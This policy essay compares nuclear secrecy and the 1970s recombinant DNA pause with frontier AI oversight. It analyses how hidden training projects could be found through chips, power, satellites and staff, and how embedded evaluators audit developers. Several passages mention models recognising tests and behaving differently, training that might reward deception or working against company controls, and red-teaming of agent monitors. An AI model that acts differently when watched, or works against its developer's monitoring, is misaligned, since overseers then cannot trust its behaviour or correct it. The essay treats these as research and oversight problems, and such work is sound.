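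Officials also approached private researchers whose work might need review, rather than relying entirely on them to come forward. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, a later head of classification at the Energy Department, told the Federation of American Scientists that there was "a long history" of this.

The Commission was well equipped to judge what KMS had. According to *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy* (Mehlhorn, 2024), the Commission's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had run a classified laser-fusion programme since at least 1963. But that programme also made the Commission the main competitor of the company it regulated.

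Without Part 26 to apply, the Commission negotiated a contract under which KMS received no public money but accepted controls on what it could disclose. The Commission's lawyers had rejected this approach two years earlier, calling it "very unorthodox" to make private people sign contracts, since a government normally governs by issuing rules. The contract avoided the constitutional problem because KMS had agreed to it, but refusing would have meant a dispute with an agency that claimed the right to classify the company's ideas.

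Brueckner's attempt to patent his fuel pellets shows how long such controls could last. He applied in July 1970, and a secrecy order issued that October stayed in force for almost four years. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. In June 1980 an appeals court overruled the office, because the law barred patents only on inventions useful *solely* in weapons, and the pellet had a peaceful use. By then the Energy Department was supporting Brueckner.

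In 1974 the company's subsidiary, KMS Fusion, announced that it had produced neutrons from a fusion reaction and promised electricity for the grid within ten years. Mehlhorn writes that the data fell far short of the company's optimistic simulations. Secrecy probably slowed KMS down, but it can't be the main reason the company fell short, since Livermore's leaders also wrongly predicted scientific breakeven by 1973. Secrecy also hurt foreign researchers. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that the Energy Department did not decide to declassify parts of Livermore's work until December 1993.

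### What the Commission's control cost

Scientists complained about the secrecy rules from the start. In 1957 the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told Congress that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what was unclassified, so people dared to publish only what they knew to be out of date. The engineering professor V. Lawrence Parsegian said that classified reactor work had produced surprisingly few patentable ideas, and that Americans were losing foreign patents because they could not disclose their inventions. Both men were campaigning for looser rules, and neither could measure how much research the rules had prevented. Industry had a more specific complaint. In 1973 the Commission still classified the detailed costs of its enrichment plants while asking companies to decide whether to invest billions of dollars in new ones.

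Secrecy can also reveal the work it is meant to hide. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He correctly concluded that their work had become secret and urged Stalin to start building a bomb.

The doctrine of private secrets was tested in court in 1979, after the Commission's time, when the government obtained an order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author, the journalist Howard Morland, said he had used only public information. Six months later, a newspaper published a letter on the same subject from another private citizen, and the government dropped the case. The magazine had legal costs of about $250,000, and no higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional. When a congressman suggested that the threat of using the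 law was a more effective weapon than the law itself, an Energy Department lawyer replied, "That may very well be true." According to FindLaw, centrifuge separation was still on the list of restricted subjects in January 2025.

The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it had to make nuclear power succeed and also decide whether each reactor was safe enough to license. One of its activity reports describes its efforts to encourage industry alongside a growing number of licence applications. In 1964 and 1965 its experts updated an old study of reactor accidents and estimated that the worst could kill 45,000 people. The Commission did not publish the update until 1973. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Commission, and the following January a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. The new agency now keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

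The Commission's two jobs gave it a reason to be lenient about reactors. They also gave it a reason to be strict about private work on centrifuges and lasers, because it sold enriched uranium and ran its own fusion programme. Companies also complained that it had sometimes failed to keep their trade secrets from competitors. The fear of secret bomb factories was sincere, and there is no good evidence that the Commission restricted private research to protect its own business, but a company that suspected it of doing so had no other agency to apply to.

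### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown a practical way to do this. Another Californian biochemist, Paul Berg, had already planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

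In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but no scientist is known to have defied it. The field was small, its members knew one another, and the pause was meant to last only until they could meet and agree on rules.

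In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. Most were molecular biologists, joined by a few lawyers and a group of journalists. The scientists decided to end a voluntary pause on some of these experiments and match the precautions to the estimated danger of each one. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, chiefly bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left out two of the questions that most worried the public.

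NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, banned a few experiments, such as copying the genes for botulinum toxin, and required each institution to set up a safety committee. NIH could see what the researchers it funded planned to do because they had to describe the work to get a grant. Its advisers could judge the plans because many of the advisers did similar experiments. NIH could stop an experiment by withdrawing the money.

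This worked reasonably well, though NIH depended heavily on researchers to report what they did. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a gene carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material, but the public found out only from a later article in *Science*. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the university's Los Angeles campus, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval and later lost federal grants.

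### Why companies followed the guidelines

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research bound only researchers with federal money, because NIH was a funding agency and no statute gave it authority over companies that had never sought a grant. Boyer had already co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, two months before NIH issued the guidelines. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies found that no combination of existing laws would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research, and recommended a new law.

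Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills over the next two years. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with power over both public and private laboratories. Scientists who had called for caution in 1974 now lobbied against the stricter bills, which they thought would freeze temporary rules into law. They also had new evidence from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where experts concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and Congress passed none of the bills.

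Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its own law on recombinant DNA research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of ordinary residents to study them. In February 1977 it made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies, which in most of the country had no legal duty to follow them.

Many companies elsewhere said that they followed the guidelines too, for mostly practical reasons:

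- While Congress was considering a law, an accident at a company that had ignored the guidelines would have made one much more likely to pass.
- If a worker or neighbour fell ill, a court might treat the guidelines as the normal standard of care.
- Companies hired from universities and worked with professors whose institutions had to comply.

In 1980 NIH set up a voluntary scheme to review companies' plans while protecting their trade secrets. NIH had no right to inspect the companies' laboratories, so the evidence that they complied comes largely from the companies themselves and shows more about what they were willing to promise than what they did.

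The guidelines also affected who won scientific races. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene, but this work required the highest level of containment. The team had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research site, where a contaminated sample left them with rat insulin instead. Genentech's collaborators succeeded first by building their insulin genes from chemicals, a method that faced lighter rules. Their method may have been better anyway, but the rules made Gilbert's work harder.

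NIH had a conflict of interest much like the Commission's, since it promoted the research it regulated. Many of its first advisers had a professional stake in the field, and the government added more members from outside science in 1978. NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly from that year on. Critics could see this as scientists excusing themselves from inconvenient rules, but a careful regulator would also have relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Nobody is known to have died because a recombinant organism escaped from a laboratory. That doesn't show whether the precautions were necessary, because the record would be the same if they had worked or if the danger had never existed.

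### Which conditions does AI share?

| Condition | Nuclear technology | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissionable material, owned by the government until 1964 | None; the materials were cheap and common | Advanced chips, mostly in private hands |
| Main source of money | Government | Government grants, then investors as well | Investors and customers |
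| Where the experts worked | Government laboratories and contractors | Universities | Private companies |
| Peaceful and dangerous uses overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What an outsider could copy | Designs, but not the material | Organisms, which reproduce themselves | Model weights |

Like both precedents, AI is dual-use, and officials would face the problem that defeated Part 26. A definition broad enough to cover every dangerous idea would also cover much ordinary research, while a narrower one would miss some dangerous ideas. A "born classified" rule for AI would face the same free-speech objections, and it would apply to a field where thousands of people already publish and share code.

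Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but a bomb always needs fissionable material, whereas controlling chips becomes much less effective once a model is trained. The Commission also started with a monopoly inherited from the Army. A government that wanted similar control over chips would have to take that control from companies that already own them.

NIH's method transfers even less well, because frontier developers do not depend on grants. When the Pentagon cut Anthropic off in 2026, the company lost federal business but continued training models. The motives that led biotechnology companies to cooperate are more likely to apply to AI developers, who also fear lawsuits, scandals and new laws. The White House Accord depends on much the same motives. But the threat of new laws was much more persuasive in 1977, when a dozen bills were moving through Congress, than in 2026, when Trump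 had ruled out federal regulation.

A pause would also be harder to arrange than it was in 1974, when scientists suspended some experiments for about seven months and the field had no products to sell. A frontier developer that stopped training for that long would risk losing customers and staff to a rival, and several of its competitors are in another country.

The expertise gap may be the hardest to close. The Commission could judge KMS's work because Livermore was doing the same research, and NIH could judge grant proposals because its advisers ran similar laboratories. No government is known to train its own frontier models. A state could acquire that expertise by building a laboratory, but its regulator would then have a product to protect, as KMS did when it took its secret to the Commission.

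## Could an undeclared AI project be found?

Unlike KMS, the developer of an undeclared AI project would not come forward, so a government would have to find the project through what the developer buys, uses and builds. No undeclared frontier project has become public, so the evidence comes from related cases, such as chip smuggling and researchers' attempts to spot ordinary data centres from space.

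A government has large advantages when it searches its own territory. If it has legal grounds, it can demand records from electricity companies, banks and employers. Abroad, it depends on satellites, spies, suppliers' records and whatever the other government agrees to share. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart concentrate on a wealthy state that hides a project from a rival. They suggest that looking for data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but not for this harder case.

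### The size of a large project

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. Suppose that it lasts 100 days and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice:

*10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips*

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the project would draw about 43 megawatts (MW), as much as roughly 40,000 American homes. In its *Methodology* for measuring data centres, the research group Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $30 billion per gigawatt, so the project would cost about $1.3 billion. A project that aimed to match the newest models would probably be larger.

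Something this size leaves several kinds of evidence, and different organisations hold each kind.

| Trace | Who holds the data | What it can show | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chip makers, server companies, customs offices, cloud companies | How many chips a buyer has, and sometimes where they are | Resale, storage, poor records |
| Electricity and cooling | Utilities and grid operators; satellite operators for heat | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, factories that never stop |
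| Buildings | Satellite operators, local permit offices | Construction, approximate size, whether the site is running | Ordinary data centres, factories, warehouses |
| Money | Banks, lenders, tax offices | Big equipment purchases, chip rental, payroll | Ordinary investment in data centres |
| Specialist staff | Employers, universities, tax and immigration offices | Experts gathering at one employer or place | Job changes, start-ups, confidential work |
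| Communications | Telecoms companies, intelligence agencies | Plans, contacts and locations | Ordinary business secrecy |

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. More than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote, so a search would mostly find irrelevant ones. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and that only three companies make the fast memory these processors need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres also contain many specialised components, whose suppliers have their own records.

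According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers can use public information to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the other 4.5 million are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips could carry out more than 30 of the training runs above at once, though the unaccounted-for chips presumably belong to many small owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or what it is doing, so a known developer could run an undeclared project entirely on chips that appear in the ownership figures.

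Chip smuggling shows how well purchase records work against buyers who want to evade them. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which covered almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But even a tenth of the alleged amount reaching China would be enough for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

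One case uses the same subtraction that UNSCOM used in Iraq. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. As in Iraq, the gap is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone broke the law. Customs data can help answer them, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an open database that uses such data to estimate which countries have the chips.

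Records can also reveal a scheme long before the public hears of it. In the largest smuggling case, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to one buyer well before prosecutors made their allegations public.

The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the group's proposal, gives its estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips if the United States and China made a deal and ordered chip companies to cooperate. The missing 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, enough for ten of the runs above.

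The AI Futures Project is unsure whether an undeclared AI project could be found. Its post *Additional research for Plan A* says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". A reader's comment under the post quotes the group's detailed estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. American officials might well still have suspicions that they could not prove.

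### Electricity, heat and buildings

A data centre that trains a model uses a lot of electricity day and night, while an office or a shop uses far less after closing time. A utility could use its billing records to pick out customers with heavy use around the clock, but many of them would be innocent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW per mine, which is more than the project in the example uses. There are also between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, according to a 2023 estimate that probably missed some.

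A government can use satellites without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Infrared images may help too, since Scher and Thiergart expect a working data centre to stay at much the same temperature all day.

Local records often supply missing details. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which may give their number and capacity. But permits describe plans that can change, and many countries do not publish permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company announcements.

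These methods also work abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 MW, based on satellite images, company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips. In Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, analysts judged that one of the site's buildings was operating in August 2026, partly because moving cooling fans had left coloured smears in the satellite image. However, Huawei had not concealed the site.

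Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites could find data centres down to around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100 equivalents. Above that size, a data centre normally needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. These stand out because the building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. At a tenth of that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

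The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. An image classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also warn that governments cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, although a site of the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

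Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one in a country. Epoch AI located several Amazon sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper mentioned the area. Its analysts searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. Without the newspaper, they might not have looked there. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW because nobody reports on them. A 43 MW project falls between the two limits, so an analyst would probably recognise it in an image but might never have a reason to look there.

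Coverage of AI data centers is improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By 6 November 2026, the group estimated that the database covered 45%, with a 90% range from 30% to 78%. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, not because it is hidden. A government with more analysts and better satellites could presumably cover much more.

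Even a perfect image of a data centre does not show which developer is using it, let alone what that developer is training. AI companies rent much of their computing power, and Epoch AI says the arrangements for a particular building are often secret, so analysts can know its location, owner and size without knowing who is using it. Analysts also make mistakes. Epoch AI once calculated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin used an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, because it had misidentified the type of cooling.

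### Money, people and communications

Banks and lenders could see the payments made by a project that spends $1.3 billion. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests looking for chip rentals and unusual hiring as well as purchases. A project that rents chips need not own a building or any hardware, but the cloud company will have a record of its account and bills. However, companies now spend so much on legitimate data centres that $1.3 billion would not attract attention by itself, so financial records would be most useful for checking a suspicion that began elsewhere.

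Scher estimates that plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could run such a project, few enough for an intelligence agency to notice if several dozen changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Flyorov noticed that physicists abroad had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred a secret atomic bomb project. Both signs would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret and their staff often leave to found start-ups.

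Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Most of the eight rely on people rather than hardware. He informally ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence work and interviews with researchers, and puts sting operations last. In a sting, officials would pretend to recruit for an illegal project to catch researchers willing to join it or chip owners willing to supply it.

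He also includes lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Screening is even harder because hidden projects are rare. If 10 out of 10,000 researchers worked on one, a test that flagged 80% of them and 10% of everyone else would correctly flag 8 people and wrongly flag 999. A weak test could still help investigators decide whom to interview again, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

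Intercepted messages could reveal things a satellite can't, including a project's purpose. They are the hardest evidence for outsiders to assess because the agencies that collect them rarely publish their successes or failures. Koopmanschap and Barten make no numerical estimate for this method. Arms treaties offer a precedent for allowing some spying of this general kind. Scher notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side monitor the other by its own means, such as satellites, and banned interference with that monitoring. But those treaties covered missiles and bombers, and did not authorize reading a private company's email.

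### Challenge inspections

A gap in chip records or an odd satellite image may justify a visit, but a government has no general right to inspect a building in another country. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created one for its members. A challenge inspection works as follows:

1. A member state names a site in another member state and explains its suspicion to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.
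2. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request if it is frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It cannot refuse them, but it can negotiate what they see in order to protect unrelated secrets.
4. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

The inspectors could therefore be inside the site about five days after the accused state learned of the visit. As written, this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms treaty, but no state has ever requested such an inspection. Scher acknowledges this when he recommends the procedure as a model for AI.

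Governments probably haven't used the procedure because they find an accusation too risky. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused state can cite the result as proof of its innocence. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. Another explanation is that the threat of inspection deterred cheating, but this seems less likely. The OPCW's own investigators concluded that Syria's air force carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, after Syria had joined the treaty, and still no government used the procedure.

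For AI, this means that a treaty could give governments a strong right of inspection that they might never use. It also means nobody knows how well the procedure works against a state determined to obstruct it. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. That might make a request feel more like a legal step than a diplomatic attack, although someone would still have to provide the evidence.

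Violations would also be harder to prove in an AI inspection, because chips in a data centre are not proof in the way that a nerve agent in a supposed fertiliser plant is. Inspectors would depend on records of how the chips were used, which are much easier to get rid of in five days than a chemical plant. Scher is more hopeful about paper trails, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results.

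A government could use an ordinary search warrant within its own borders, but a warrant normally requires a suspected offence. Training a model in secret is usually legal in the United States, so American police could know where an undeclared project was and still have no grounds to enter.

### A shrinking target

These methods all work best on large projects, but the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. RAND, the American research institute, reports that for language models it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is a nearly threefold fall each year. Barnett collected estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table applies two rates from that range to the 29,000-chip project.

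| Years from now | Chips, if needs fall threefold a year | Power at the threefold rate | Chips, if needs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 43 MW | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 14 MW | 2,900 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.8 MW | 290 |
| 3 | 1,070 | 1.6 MW | 29 |

At the slower rate, the project's power use would fall below Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW limit in about 16 months. Newer chips would make it fall faster. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the amount of work chips do per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year, which would cut the project's power use after three years from 1.6 MW to about 0.4 MW.

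These figures are uncertain in both directions. RAND's data end in 2023, and the higher estimates may reflect a real acceleration or a different way of measuring. A hidden project would also have to learn the improved methods, which developers increasingly keep secret. After three years it would have a model only as good as today's, while competitors working openly with far more chips would have better ones. That delay would matter a good deal for cyberattack, since defenders could have used the better models to fix their software. It would matter less for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears.

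Research takes even less hardware than training. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models, which found that developers had made about half of them with fewer than 8 H100 equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. His admission is more persuasive because he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has every reason to hope that a ban on research could be checked.

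But a small cluster is not enough to build a frontier model. Even the last row of the table lists 1,070 chips, more than 130 times as many as an eight-chip cluster has. Scher also reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to be sure of a new method would have to test it on more chips, which would make them easier to detect. A government should therefore expect to miss much secret research, but it has a reasonable chance of noticing when someone uses the results to train a large model.

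Open-weight models may matter sooner than any of this, since the NCSC forecasts that they will be only about a year behind in cyber abilities. In a year, at the threefold rate, a hidden training run would still need 9,600 chips and 14 MW, which is just large enough for satellites to detect. But by then people could download a comparable model instead of training one. For that capability, a search for large data centres would be useful for roughly as long as open models lagged behind. If the lag grew or developers stopped releasing weights, the search would stay useful longer.

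### What an empty search proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a hidden project. It searches and finds nothing. The better the search was, the more reassured the government should be.

Imagine 1,000 such suspicions, of which 100 are correct. A search that detects 80% of hidden projects finds 80 of them and misses 20. The other 900 suspicions were wrong, so the government is left with 920 empty searches, 20 of which missed something. The chance of a hidden project has fallen from 10% to about 2%. If the search detects only 30%, it misses 70 projects out of 970 empty searches, and the chance is still about 7%. In general, if *p* is the chance before the search and *d* is the share of hidden projects that the search detects:

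*chance after finding nothing = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)*

This assumes that investigators clear up every false alarm. It also requires a value for *d*, which nobody has measured for AI projects. The nearest figure is Epoch AI's estimate of the share of chip smuggling that investigators detect. Its median is 25%, with a range in the main text of 10% to 80% (a note gives 10% to 60%), and it is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With a detection rate of 25%, a search that found nothing would lower the 10% chance only to 7.7%. A whole training project has more parts than a smuggling scheme and may be easier to notice, but the estimate is still a reason not to assume a detection rate of 80%.

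The value of *d* also depends on the project's size. The same search might detect 80% of projects that use 43 MW and 30% of those that use 1.6 MW. A government that found nothing could then be fairly confident that no large project existed, but it would have learned little about small ones.

Starting assumptions matter just as much. If the government had thought a hidden project as likely as not, and a search able to detect 80% of such projects found nothing, the chance that one existed would still be 17%. If the search could detect only 30%, the chance would be 41%. This is one reason inspectors could not settle the argument about Iraq. People who were already convinced that it had weapons could lower their estimate only slightly each time a search found none.

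Combining search methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Four independent searches that each detect 30% of projects would together detect 76%, and finding nothing in all four would lower a 10% chance that a project exists to 2.6%. The searches would help much less if they all depended on the same tip about where to look.

A search that finds nothing also goes out of date, because a project could start the following month. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that reliable tracking of new chips would remove most of this problem. Governments would then have to search only for chips made before the tracking began.

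## How can a known developer be checked?

A government that knows where a developer operates doesn't need to search for hidden sites, but it still has to find out what happens inside. Because the developer controls most of the evidence, officials could turn to outsiders who work in the company, the company's employees, or records of what its chips have done.

### What outsiders need to see

In most outside testing, a developer gives an evaluator one finished model for a short time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let SecureBio test Astra for five business days before release, but that SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

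Evaluators given more time with a finished model would learn more about what it can do, but little about how the developer trained it or what the model has done inside the company. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Someone inside the company could compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work.

| Question | What an evaluator needs | Is the finished model enough? |
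|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The model without its safeguards, and enough time | Mostly |
| Did training reward deception or rule-breaking? | Training tasks, scores and earlier checkpoints | No |
| What has the model done inside the company? | Activity logs, incident reports and staff interviews | No |
| Would the company notice if it misbehaved? | The monitoring systems, and permission to attack them | No |
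| Are there other models or training runs? | A list of runs, and chip records to compare with it | No |

METR had some of this access before any developer embedded its staff. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, the company supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff later spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. Both exercises required more than access to a finished model.

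Inside access can also show what a company left out of its public statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close to a factor of two the company thought it was.

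### Resident inspectors

Scher proposes permanent auditors for AI companies, citing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The commission requires plants to give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees, and plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

The access Anthropic has given METR is superficially similar, but METR is there by invitation. The Commission chooses its own inspectors and can fine a plant or order it to shut down. METR can publish its findings, but it depends on others to act on them.

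Nuclear inspectors can also compare a plant against detailed technical standards. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies do not make standard safety claims that anyone could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. For now, an auditor could do little more than check that a company has kept its own promises, which is what Illinois will require.

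Even with standards, inspectors on site can miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The leak had gone on for years while federal inspectors worked at the plant.

### The agreements of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. The companies then had to negotiate what the evaluators could see and publish. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies initially sought significant control over publication because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

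Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about OpenAI's terms, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes it at length.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
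| Stated limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Access depends on what each evaluation needs |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic cannot veto them | OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can dispute them in public | Can cover evidence behind a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |

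Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against OpenAI's controls, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to investigate the training or the attempts inside the company.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, however, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against repeating an employee's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its staff's evidence. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

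Zvi argues that OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. That seems right, because OpenAI offers evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, with the resources chosen for each project, while METR has close to an employee's access at Anthropic. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still widen access.

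Anthropic treats some evaluators differently from METR, and Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only those in the third have employee-like access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier, so Anthropic can decide whether the public sees its review.

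METR published its first large study under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted these details because they could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, as far as possible without revealing the redacted details.

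Readers cannot see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts could easily have read it differently. Relying on METR is still much better than trusting Anthropic alone, but a government that wanted to check METR's reasoning would need the unredacted evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators?

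Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR comes close to this standard. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. METR has acknowledged that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

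METR can now afford to refuse payment. CNBC (2026) reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It is still small, with fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Accenture, a consulting firm, is in a more awkward position. Its AI business, Faculty, is also embedding evaluators at Anthropic, but Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but it would still have commercial reasons to regret a report that damaged Anthropic. Anthropic itself says long-term funding for evaluators should come from a common pool or governments.

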